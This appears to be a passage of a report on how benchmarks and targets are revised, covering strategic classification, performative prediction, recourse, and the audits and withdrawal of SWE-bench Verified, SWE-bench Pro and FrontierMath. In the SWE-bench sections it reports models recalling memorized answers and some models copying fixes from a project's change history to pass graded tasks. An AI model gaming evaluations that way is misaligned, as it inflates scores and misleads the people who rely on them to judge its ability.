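Maintainers who make a benchmark harder whenever models beat it seem to be using a high $k$. A developer might respond by holding back a strong result or releasing improvements in small steps. But a harder benchmark is harder for every developer, whereas a factory that produces more raises its own target. A developer who holds back gives up first place and can't stop a rival from triggering the revision. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which workers held back substantially when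 there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

Higher targets don't always discourage people in real workplaces either. *The Ratchet Effect* used annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after good performance, but the managers who had done well considered their next target easier. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Neither study observed AI developers, and the effect would be hard to measure on a leaderboard because a result that a developer never submits isn't recorded. I expect the effect to be strongest where a single customer sets targets for a single supplier, because the supplier has no rival to fear.

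### Rules that allow for adaptation

A rule-maker who expects people to adapt can allow for it in the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and a "Contestant" who has seen the rule can pay to change a case before the Jury judges it. The Jury tries to give the verdict that the original case deserved, while the Contestant wants acceptance at the lowest cost. The Jury's problem of choosing a good rule is called *strategic classification*.

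Their example is a school that admits children according to the number of books at home, which correlates with success in school. Parents can respond by filling the attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants to admit children whose homes originally had more than 100 books, and that each family would buy up to 50 books to get a place. If the cutoff is 100, families that started with 60 will buy 40 more and get in. If the cutoff is 150, they won't, and the school admits the children it wanted. But a family with 120 books now has to buy 30 that nobody will read.

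For costs of this simple kind, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method classified the reviews more accurately than a standard method, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimated costs were substantially wrong.

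People can respond to a rule by gaming it or by getting better at what it is meant to measure. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this choice, assuming that manipulation is easier than real improvement but tends to raise a score by less. In the model, a firm that anticipates manipulation sets a stricter threshold, which leads unqualified people to improve, though some qualified people still manipulate their scores.

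What the rule measures also matters. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) compared features that cause an outcome with features that are only correlated with it. In their loan example, higher income may help someone repay, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a demanding rule based only on causes makes no errors once people can adapt enough to meet it. In the invented example of the two teams, this result would favour a test that Team A could pass only by learning to repair programs. Team A would then have spent its 40 hours learning a skill that a later test might still reward.

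### When repeated revision settles down

Many rule-makers don't work out people's responses in advance. They publish a rule, see what happens and revise it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this process for models whose predictions affect what they predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge more interest, for instance, which makes default more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using it, retraining chooses

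$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on a case $z$. The model is *stable* if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is a minimum on how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

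$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$, and the smoothness bound $\beta$ limits how much that shift can tilt the error curve. A tilt moves the curve's lowest point less when the curve bends more sharply, and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on that bending. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1.

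Retraining can cycle instead of settling. Suppose drivers always trust a traffic forecast. When it predicts a jam on a road, they avoid the road and it stays clear. After retraining on that day, the forecast predicts a clear road, so everyone takes it and it jams. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining may still settle in some cases that break the condition, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this is no longer guaranteed. Sudden jumps in people's behaviour are a particular problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) calls them common in practice and gives a case in which no stable model exists. A slightly higher pass mark could cause such a jump if it led a whole group of developers to give up on a test.

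Decades earlier, the economists Kydland and Prescott considered a similar problem, in which governments estimate how the economy works, set a policy, and then estimate again after people have adapted. In most of their examples, the process settled on a policy worse than the best available. In some plausible examples, it never settled and made the economy less stable.

Retraining can converge to a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem in which, for any sensitivity between half the limit and the limit itself, retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error once people have responded. The rule-maker might conclude that this model works well because it no longer needs updating.

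The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when the rule-maker uses it. This leaves out people who learn from past revisions and begin to prepare for the next one.

### Who leads and who follows

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both a classifier's designer and the agents it classifies learn over time. They found that the two sides' relative speed determines which one leads, meaning which has to plan for the other's response. Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week. If a spam filter stays the same for months, they can find the emails that best get past it, so its designer has to plan for that. If the filter retrains every few hours, spammers gain little by beating the current version. The spammers then lead, because they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter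 has reacted.

Both sides can be better off when the people being judged lead. In one of the paper's models, a rule-maker predicts an outcome from a feature that people can inflate. Suppose the feature's true effect has size 1 and people can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If the rule-maker leads, people inflate it by the full 2 units. The rule-maker's error is then 0.40 above the unavoidable minimum, and people gain 0.40. If the people lead, they inflate the feature by only 1 unit, because any more would make the rule-maker give it too little weight. The rule-maker's extra error falls to 0.25, and people's gain rises to 0.50. If people can inflate the feature by no more than 1 unit, the order makes no difference.

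These results require a large difference in speed, a rule-maker who can judge how quickly people adapt, and a population that acts as one, which rival developers don't. A developer who holds back from exploiting a test is the only one who loses by it, while everyone benefits from a more informative test. Maintainers who update a benchmark once a year should therefore expect developers to adapt to it fully between updates. When a provider can change its deployment policy within a day but its customers need months to rebuild their products, the customers have to choose products that will remain viable after the provider reacts.

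### Advice that a new model no longer honours

Some of the clearest stranded strategies come from *algorithmic recourse*, which is advice to people rejected by a model on what to change to be accepted. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant to pay off two credit cards. The applicant pays them off, but the bank has updated its model in the meantime and refuses again. The applicant followed the bank's own instructions, and the cost of doing so is easy to identify. On Brown's theory, the bank caused the applicant's expectation about as directly as it could.

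Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested whether advice on how to reverse a model's rejection still works after the model is updated. They trained a model on one set of data, generated advice for everyone it rejected, and trained a second model in the same way on data that was newer, corrected or from a different place. They measured how often people who followed the advice would still be rejected by the second model. Using data from credit scoring, education and criminal justice, they found that all three kinds of change could invalidate advice from the leading methods.

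The usual methods look for the cheapest change that will get someone accepted, which tends to put people only just over the line. Rawal and colleagues proved that cheaper advice is at least as likely to fail, on average, when the line moves. In a simplified linear model, if people who follow the advice end up an average of $1/\rho$ past the old line and the line then moves against them by $\delta$, the share who fail is

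$$1-e^{-\rho\delta}.$$

About 39% of the advice fails if the line moves by half the average margin, and about 63% fails if it moves by the full average margin. These percentages are calculated from the formula, not measured at a real bank.

One remedy is to give people more demanding advice. The method of Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, looks for the plausible update most likely to defeat a piece of advice, adjusts the advice to survive it, and repeats the search. In effect it chooses

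$$x''=\arg\min_{x''}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\left(\mathcal{M}_{\delta}(x''),1\right)+\lambda\,c(x,x''),$$

where $x$ describes the applicant now, $x''$ the applicant after following the advice, $\Delta$ the set of plausible updates, $\mathcal{M}_{\delta}$ the updated model and $c$ the cost of the change. The loss $\ell$ is small when the updated model accepts the applicant, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters.

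Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method on lending and education data. One test used a German credit dataset of about 1,000 applicants and a second version that corrected coding errors in the first. They report robustness of 67–100%, substantially better than existing methods, without making the advice substantially harder to follow. If those figures are the share of advice that still worked, about a third failed in the worst case. The method also assumes that updates are small, so it offers little protection if the bank decides to stop making that kind of loan.

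The bank could instead honour its earlier advice, whatever the new model predicts. This exempts existing holders from the change, and the bank bears the cost. The remedy works well when the update reflects a small change in the data, but less well when the old model was badly wrong, because the bank may then lend to people who can't repay, which harms them too. An expiry date on the advice would limit that risk and tell applicants how long they have. If a bank does neither, it should expect future applicants to put less effort into following its advice.

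### Commitment and discretion

A *commitment* is a binding promise about how, when or whether an objective will change. A promise never to change it encourages people to invest, but it also gives them unlimited time to find and use its flaws. Full discretion lets the rule-maker fix those flaws immediately but makes investment riskier.

Suppose preparing for a benchmark takes 100 hours and is worth the equivalent of 15 hours a month while the benchmark lasts. If the maintainers promise to keep it for a year, the preparation is worth 180 hours. If they instead have a 20% chance of replacing it at the end of each month, it will last five months on average, and the preparation is worth only 75 hours. A developer would prepare in the first case but not in the second.

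Uncertainty about revision also discourages developers from learning tricks that only help on the current test, which is a point in favour of discretion. It has less effect on general skills, because they will probably be useful on the next test as well. I therefore think commitment matters less for benchmarks than for deployment policies, because a business that builds around one provider's rules may have little it can reuse when those rules change.

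Kydland and Prescott favoured rules over discretion. Freixas and colleagues agree that their planner always gains from being able to commit, since it could at least promise to do whatever it would have done anyway. They suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit: a successor may not feel bound by the promise, a detailed plan takes a lot of work to write, and the planner may later learn something it should act on. They also cite Bengt Holmström, who showed that a planner who commits to a procedure for revising targets does better than one who commits to fixed targets. Holmström's result suggests that maintainers should commit to a way of changing a benchmark rather than to the benchmark itself.

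Maintainers can publish a revision schedule so that developers know how long their preparation will be useful. For example, they might promise a new version every January and only corrections of errors in between, although developers would have less reason to prepare as January approached. The schedule would also need an exception for exploits, but if the exception were too broad, maintainers could change whatever they liked and developers could rely on the schedule less. To limit this risk, maintainers could define in advance what counts as an exploit and let someone outside the organisation decide disputed cases.

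Another compromise is a hidden test set, where the maintainers commit to the skill they will test but keep the questions secret. Developers can then prepare for the skill without memorising answers. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. A developer who submits many slightly different models might learn a good deal about a hidden test from their scores.

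Secrecy can also mislead the maintainers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that an institution that hides its rule no longer knows what people believe the rule is. If it assumes they are responding to the real rule, it can misjudge what they will do. Outsiders also lose the chance to find mistakes. Xiao and Cai could trace RuleArena's tax errors to a skipped step only because they could examine the program behind the answer key.

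Maintainers could keep questions secret while they are in use and publish them on a fixed date after retiring them. Outsiders could then check the old scores, though any correction would come too late for a developer who had already lost a contract over a faulty question.

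## How benchmarks are corrected, replaced and withdrawn

SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can repair real software, has been revised and replaced since its creators published it in 2023. In 2024 they helped OpenAI cut it down to a checked set, SWE-bench Verified. In 2026 OpenAI dropped the checked set in favor of a harder successor from another company, then dropped the successor too.

### The first correction

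The original test has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a reported fault that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. The fix must pass all of these tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

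According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people rating each one. They looked for descriptions that left out something the model needed to know and for tests that would reject a good solution. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose the final 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new set.

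A score can double because the test became fairer or easier. To tell which, OpenAI grouped the problems by how long a developer would need to solve them, and found that scores also rose within the groups. If the reviewers had only removed hard problems, scores within each group should have stayed about the same. The check isn't conclusive, because problems that take the same time can differ in difficulty, and the reviewers may have objected more often to the harder ones.

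OpenAI also had a safety reason for the correction. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities, it used SWE-bench as one measure of how well a model can act on its own. A test that rejects good solutions could make a model look safer than it is.

### Two faults that survived the check

For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the problems 64 times and picked out 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). OpenAI had deliberately looked where faults were likely, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But those 82 problems alone are 16.4% of the 500, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given in *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation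 that tests models and tracks AI progress. The method also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because a model passes them easily and the problems are then not selected for review.

Scores are too low when tests check for things that the problem description doesn't mention. In about 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a detail missing from the description. One of these problems is to improve the diagrams that pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can draw. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which is the name the original programmer chose. A model that solves the problem but picks another name fails before the tests check any diagrams. In about 26 other problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out altogether.

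*Contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data, makes scores too high. The hidden tests for one problem, taken from the website-building toolkit Django, require a setting called `edit_only` that the problem's description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, and concluded that the tests would check for the new behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

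OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether other companies' models had been exposed to the answers too. GPT-5 was given each problem, the original fix and the tests, and could question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. It varied its approach to try to draw out details it hadn't supplied. A second model graded the answers, a further check looked for hints in GPT-5's questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. OpenAI didn't publish how often each model did this, so the results don't show which model's scores gained most from the exposure.

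SWE-bench's maintainers had checked for copying differently, by comparing developers' submitted answers with the original fixes, ignoring code comments (SWE-bench, 2025). On the Verified set, an average of 6.7% of a submission's answers contained the original fix exactly, and the highest rate was 13%, apart from one submission at 78.7%. That outlier was probably due to an upload mistake. The developer had submitted 2,236 answers instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted were exact matches. These low rates make wholesale copying unlikely, but they don't rule out cases like the Django one, where a model reproduced one memorized name and generated the rest. Some exact matches also don't involve copying, because programmers often fix a one-line fault in the same way.

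Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public problems make the test invalid. Press argues that the first models tested can't have memorised the answers, because they scored close to zero even though the projects were public. This is a good reply to the claim that a public test is worthless from the start, but a weaker one to OpenAI's evidence that later models could reproduce some of the answers.

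Memorization helps most on the problems with unfair tests, so contamination and unfair tests don't cancel out. Suppose two models can each write a working fix for 450 of the 500 problems, including 74 of the 82 faulty ones, and the tests for every faulty problem require some unstated detail. A model that has memorized none of these details fails all 74 and scores 75.2%. A model that has memorized half of them scores 82.6%. Both scores are below the 90% of problems the models can fix, and the second model's 7-point lead reflects no difference in skill. That lead is larger than the rise in the best published score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI dropped the test.

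If all 82 faulty problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by a testing firm, had Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered what the tests required. But a stronger model may also be better at inferring a project's conventions from the rest of its code, and some of the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought. The total score isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. By then the top three models were within four problems of one another, and Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

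### A replacement that lasted four and a half months

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified on 23 February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, made by Scale AI. Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. When OpenAI probed models for contamination, it found fewer and milder signs of it with Pro than with Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the announcement didn't mention an audit of Pro's tests, although OpenAI had just found that unfair tests were one of the two problems with Verified, and Pro's tasks also came from the histories of real projects.

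The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also moved to SWE-Bench Pro, adding it to its public dashboard for tracking AI progress. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described the change as giving a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

In May 2026 a startup called Datacurve published an audit of Pro alongside its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model set-ups three times on each task, and had an AI judge decide whether each attempt had solved it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Pro's graders had rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. Both figures seem to be shares of all attempts, since they add up to roughly the third of verdicts that Datacurve considered wrong.

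Datacurve also measured how often models copied the fix from a project's change history, the practice that led Artificial Analysis to drop Pro the following month. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Copied fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Epoch AI prevents such copying in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the original report and cutting off network access.

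OpenAI then audited all 731 of Pro's public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

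Some tasks had the same faults as those in Verified, and others had misleading descriptions. The Decoder reported that one task's instructions asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents considered it the main fault in only 4.1%.

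The best score on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise must have come from something other than repairing software well. The model that scored 80.3% failed 144 tasks. The AI agents had found 200 broken tasks, about 30 of them merely too lenient, which leaves some 170 whose tests or descriptions should have made a capable model fail. The best model must have passed at least 26 of those, possibly through memory, lucky guesses or copying. The totals don't show how much of the remaining improvement was real.

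OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on 8 July 2026 (the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). It named no replacement this time, but asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, because programmers who write tests for their own project usually check one particular change and have no reason to allow for other solutions.

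### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in a more orderly way. The benchmark has several hundred original problems, nearly all of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. On 11 May 2026, Epoch said on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. It promised corrected scores after people had checked the flags thoroughly.

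Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in its change log, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in the research-level Tier 4. Epoch kept version 1 available, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still linked to it in November.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores were higher across the board on version 2 and that the models' rankings were similar, but didn't give the average increase. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, but those figures are little help in measuring the effect of the corrections because the model was new. Comparing one model's scores on both versions is a better way to measure it. Epoch ran a selection of older models on version 2, including recent Claude Opus models, according to the copy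 of its posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

The rankings hardly moved, which makes sense. When the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses a mark. Stronger models solve more problems, so they lose more marks, and correcting the key should mostly widen the gaps between models without changing their order.

### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

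OpenAI competes on the tests that it endorses and drops. Its coding agent had done badly on the version of Pro in Artificial Analysis' index, so OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped trusting Pro. It withdrew its recommendation of Pro the day before it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Datacurve had reported serious faults in Pro six weeks earlier, and Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its index.

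Datacurve isn't neutral either, because it was promoting a rival benchmark, but it published the tasks, the grading software and a record of every attempt so that others could check its findings. Scale AI, which maintains Pro, sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks. SWE-bench lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among its supporters. Almost everyone with the money and skill to audit a coding benchmark has some stake in the result, so it matters a great deal whether they publish evidence that a rival can check. OpenAI identified the faulty pylint and Django problems by their codes, which anyone can look up.

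OpenAI also had limited power over SWE-bench Verified. It could stop reporting its own scores and advise others to do the same, but it couldn't shut the benchmark down. Four days before the announcement, the maintainers had updated their official leaderboard with a full run of current models. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed this because the results didn't come from the companies that make the models. Vals AI kept adding models for another six months.

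OpenAI has a different kind of stake in FrontierMath because it commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It can see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which Epoch planned to give it only the problems. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

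Epoch was late to disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. It needed OpenAI's permission, and asked for it before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically. Its contract hadn't prevented it from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

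In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter called the funding an obvious conflict of interest. The discussion also included the argument that a written promise about how OpenAI used the problems would expose the company to more legal risk than a vague verbal one. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wanted Epoch to test OpenAI's models on problems that nobody at the company had seen. The set of 50 problems wouldn't allow such a test, because OpenAI would have the questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them or train a model on similar ones.

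Epoch replied that a benchmark of this quality is expensive, that it had approached several possible funders, and that OpenAI had contributed technical expertise as well as money. It also argued that working with companies gives a benchmark more influence, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. Epoch now states on the benchmark's pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

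Version 2 provides a modest check on the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI trained a model on the old answer key. Such a model would have learned some wrong answers, so correcting the key would have lowered its score while raising its rivals' scores. Epoch reported higher scores for every model, which gives no sign of this. But a model trained on the correct part of the key would have kept its advantage, so the check can't completely rule out such training.

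### What developers lost and what they could expect

The corrections to FrontierMath are as easy to justify as those to RuleArena's tax key. They also made very little work obsolete, because developers without access to FrontierMath's answer key couldn't have adapted to its mistakes. For the same reason, the month's warning helped readers more than developers. Readers knew not to put much weight on the published scores until the new ones came out.

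Moving from SWE-bench Verified to Pro was a bigger change, because it made the test harder and added three languages. A developer who had concentrated on repairing Python programs would expect to do worse on Pro even after earning every mark on Verified legitimately. DeepSWE is harder still, with reference solutions that add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE, which VentureBeat took as a sign that some mid-range models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tests. But the longer tasks could explain much of that drop without any contamination.

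As with Team A, what developers lost also depended on whether they had prepared with tricks or with real skills. Remembering that pylint's tests require a function called `get_annotation` is a trick, and repairing Python programs is a skill. Habits that suited a benchmark's instructions are harder to classify. Pro's instructions prohibited modifying any tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in 28% and 18% of attempts on Pro, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE, which had no such instruction. A developer who trained a model heavily on Pro might have taught it to skip writing and running new tests, which helps in ordinary work. None of the announcements included an estimate of how much time or money developers had spent on preparation.

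OpenAI gave developers who relied on SWE-bench Verified no advance notice of when it would drop the benchmark. It had already stopped reporting scores when it made the announcement. But developers had reason to expect trouble, because OpenAI had said when it launched the set in 2024 that models had probably seen some of the problems, since they came from public projects. On Kaplow's view, a developer who invested anyway should have allowed for the risk.

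Developers who moved to Pro have a somewhat better complaint, because OpenAI had told them to. On Brown's theory, an agency can be responsible for an expectation it carelessly creates, and it was careless to recommend a test without checking for the fault that had just ruined the previous one. But the complaint is weakened by OpenAI's having said that Pro wasn't perfect and recommended it only until better tests were ready. Developers also didn't have to rely on a competitor's recommendation, since the tasks were public and they could have audited a sample themselves, as Datacurve did.

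Keeping the old version of a benchmark available takes little effort, and it lets developers show that earlier scores were genuine and lets critics keep looking for faults. SWE-bench's website still offers the original 2,294 problems alongside the later sets, and Vals AI has preserved its old results. Old scores may still become less visible, however. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified. The models then did significantly better on the same problems, and Epoch's default graph now omits all results from before the upgrade.

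Frequent revision can also make preparation pointless, even if each change is justified. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its Coding Agent Index between May and November 2026. Its software engineering test was at first a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, then changed to DeepSWE in June and to FrontierCode in October. A developer who began a six-month project in May to do well on that part of the index would have finished after the test had changed twice.

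## Keeping scores comparable across versions

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 led the August version of its Intelligence Index with a score of 63 but scored 51 on the September version. In October a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, took first place with 58. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests three times between the August and October results, so someone who compared only the leading scores could wrongly conclude that the best models had got worse.

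### Four ways to compare versions

The most direct method is *back-filling*, which means running older models on the new version. It needs no assumption about how the two versions are related, but the old models have to be available and unchanged, and running them takes time. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. Back-filling can also be unfair to old models. For example, OpenAI rated early versions of OpenAI Five, its game-playing system, in the final version of the game, which those early versions hadn't trained for.

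If testers can back-fill only some models, they can use those to estimate scores for the rest. This is *linking*, and its simplest form is linear:

$$\text{new}=m_{\text{new}}+\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}\left(\text{old}-m_{\text{old}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the average score of the models that took both versions, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores. A model that scored one standard deviation above average on the old version gets an estimated score one standard deviation above average on the new one.

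The Intelligence Index moved from version 4.0 to 4.1 on 16 June 2026. Six models appear both in the announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026) and in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a list of the index's scores from nine days earlier. Their average fell from 56.5 to 47.8, while their standard deviation rose from 3.51 to 5.55, so the formula is

$$\text{new}=47.8+1.58\,(\text{old}-56.5).$$

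| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | 49.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 45.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 40.0 |

It is fairer to test the formula on a model that wasn't used to fit it. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (lmlearning.cn, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 at 54 on version 4.0. The formula converts that to 44 on version 4.1, where the model actually scored 43. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 4 points too low, perhaps because the new tests suit it or because the two lists used different settings for how long it could reason. An error of that size matters on a leaderboard where first and second place are a point apart.

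Linear linking also can't predict a change of order, because a higher old score always produces a higher estimate. In the invented example, Team A scored 80 on the old test and Team B scored 70. Linear linking estimates that they would score 68 and 50 on the new test, but they actually scored 50 and 68. Both estimates are wrong by 18 points, even though the estimated scores have the same average and spread as the actual ones.

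Another method is to keep some questions in both versions and apply *item response theory*, a set of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of those who answer them on one scale. In a common form, the probability that a model with ability $C$ answers a question of difficulty $D$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

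Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the shared questions have difficulty 0. An old model answers half of them correctly, so its ability is 0. A new model answers 88% correctly, so its ability is 2. If the new model gets half of the newly added questions right, those have difficulty 2, and the old model would get about 12% of them right. The testers can work this out without running the old model again. But the calculation assumes that the shared questions are as hard for new models as for old ones. If their answers have leaked into the new model's training data, the estimates of its ability and of the added questions' difficulty will both be too high.

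The last option is to freeze the old score and label it with its version, without converting it. This requires the fewest assumptions, but it leaves readers with two lists that they can compare only through models that appear on both.

### What examiners require of a conversion

Exam boards have dealt with this problem for much longer, because they need new questions for every sitting. They call a conversion *equating* if it makes scores from two versions interchangeable. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) discusses five usual requirements for equating.

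Both versions have to measure the same thing with equal reliability, since a test-taker relying on lucky guesses would prefer the noisier one. The conversion has to be symmetrical, so that converting a score to the new scale and back returns the original. The linear formula above meets this requirement, but an ordinary regression, which predicts one score from the other, does not, because it pulls estimates towards the average in both directions. Test-takers should have no reason to prefer either version. The conversion should also be about the same whichever group of test-takers the examiners base it on.

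AI benchmarks often fail the last requirement. Between versions 4.3 and 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fell from 44 to 32. A conversion based on closed models alone would probably give open-weight models scores that are much too high.

Even exam boards can't always make scores from different versions of a test interchangeable. In 2016 the College Board redesigned the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and cut the maximum score from 2400 to 1600. It then had to publish tables of corresponding scores for colleges that received both old and new results. The tables are useful for admissions, but they can't make two differently designed exams equivalent. The blogger datamager modelled an AI index on the SAT on the grounds that a score from 2015 is comparable to one from 2025, but those years fall on either side of the redesign.

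AI testers have one advantage over exam boards, which is that they can give both versions of a test to a stored model in exactly the same state, for as long as someone keeps it running. A student who sits a second exam a year later has learned and forgotten things in the meantime.

### METR's time horizons

METR reports a model's ability as its 50% *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Although this score is expressed in units of time, it can still shift when the test changes. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, the estimates for the same models changed by up to 57%.

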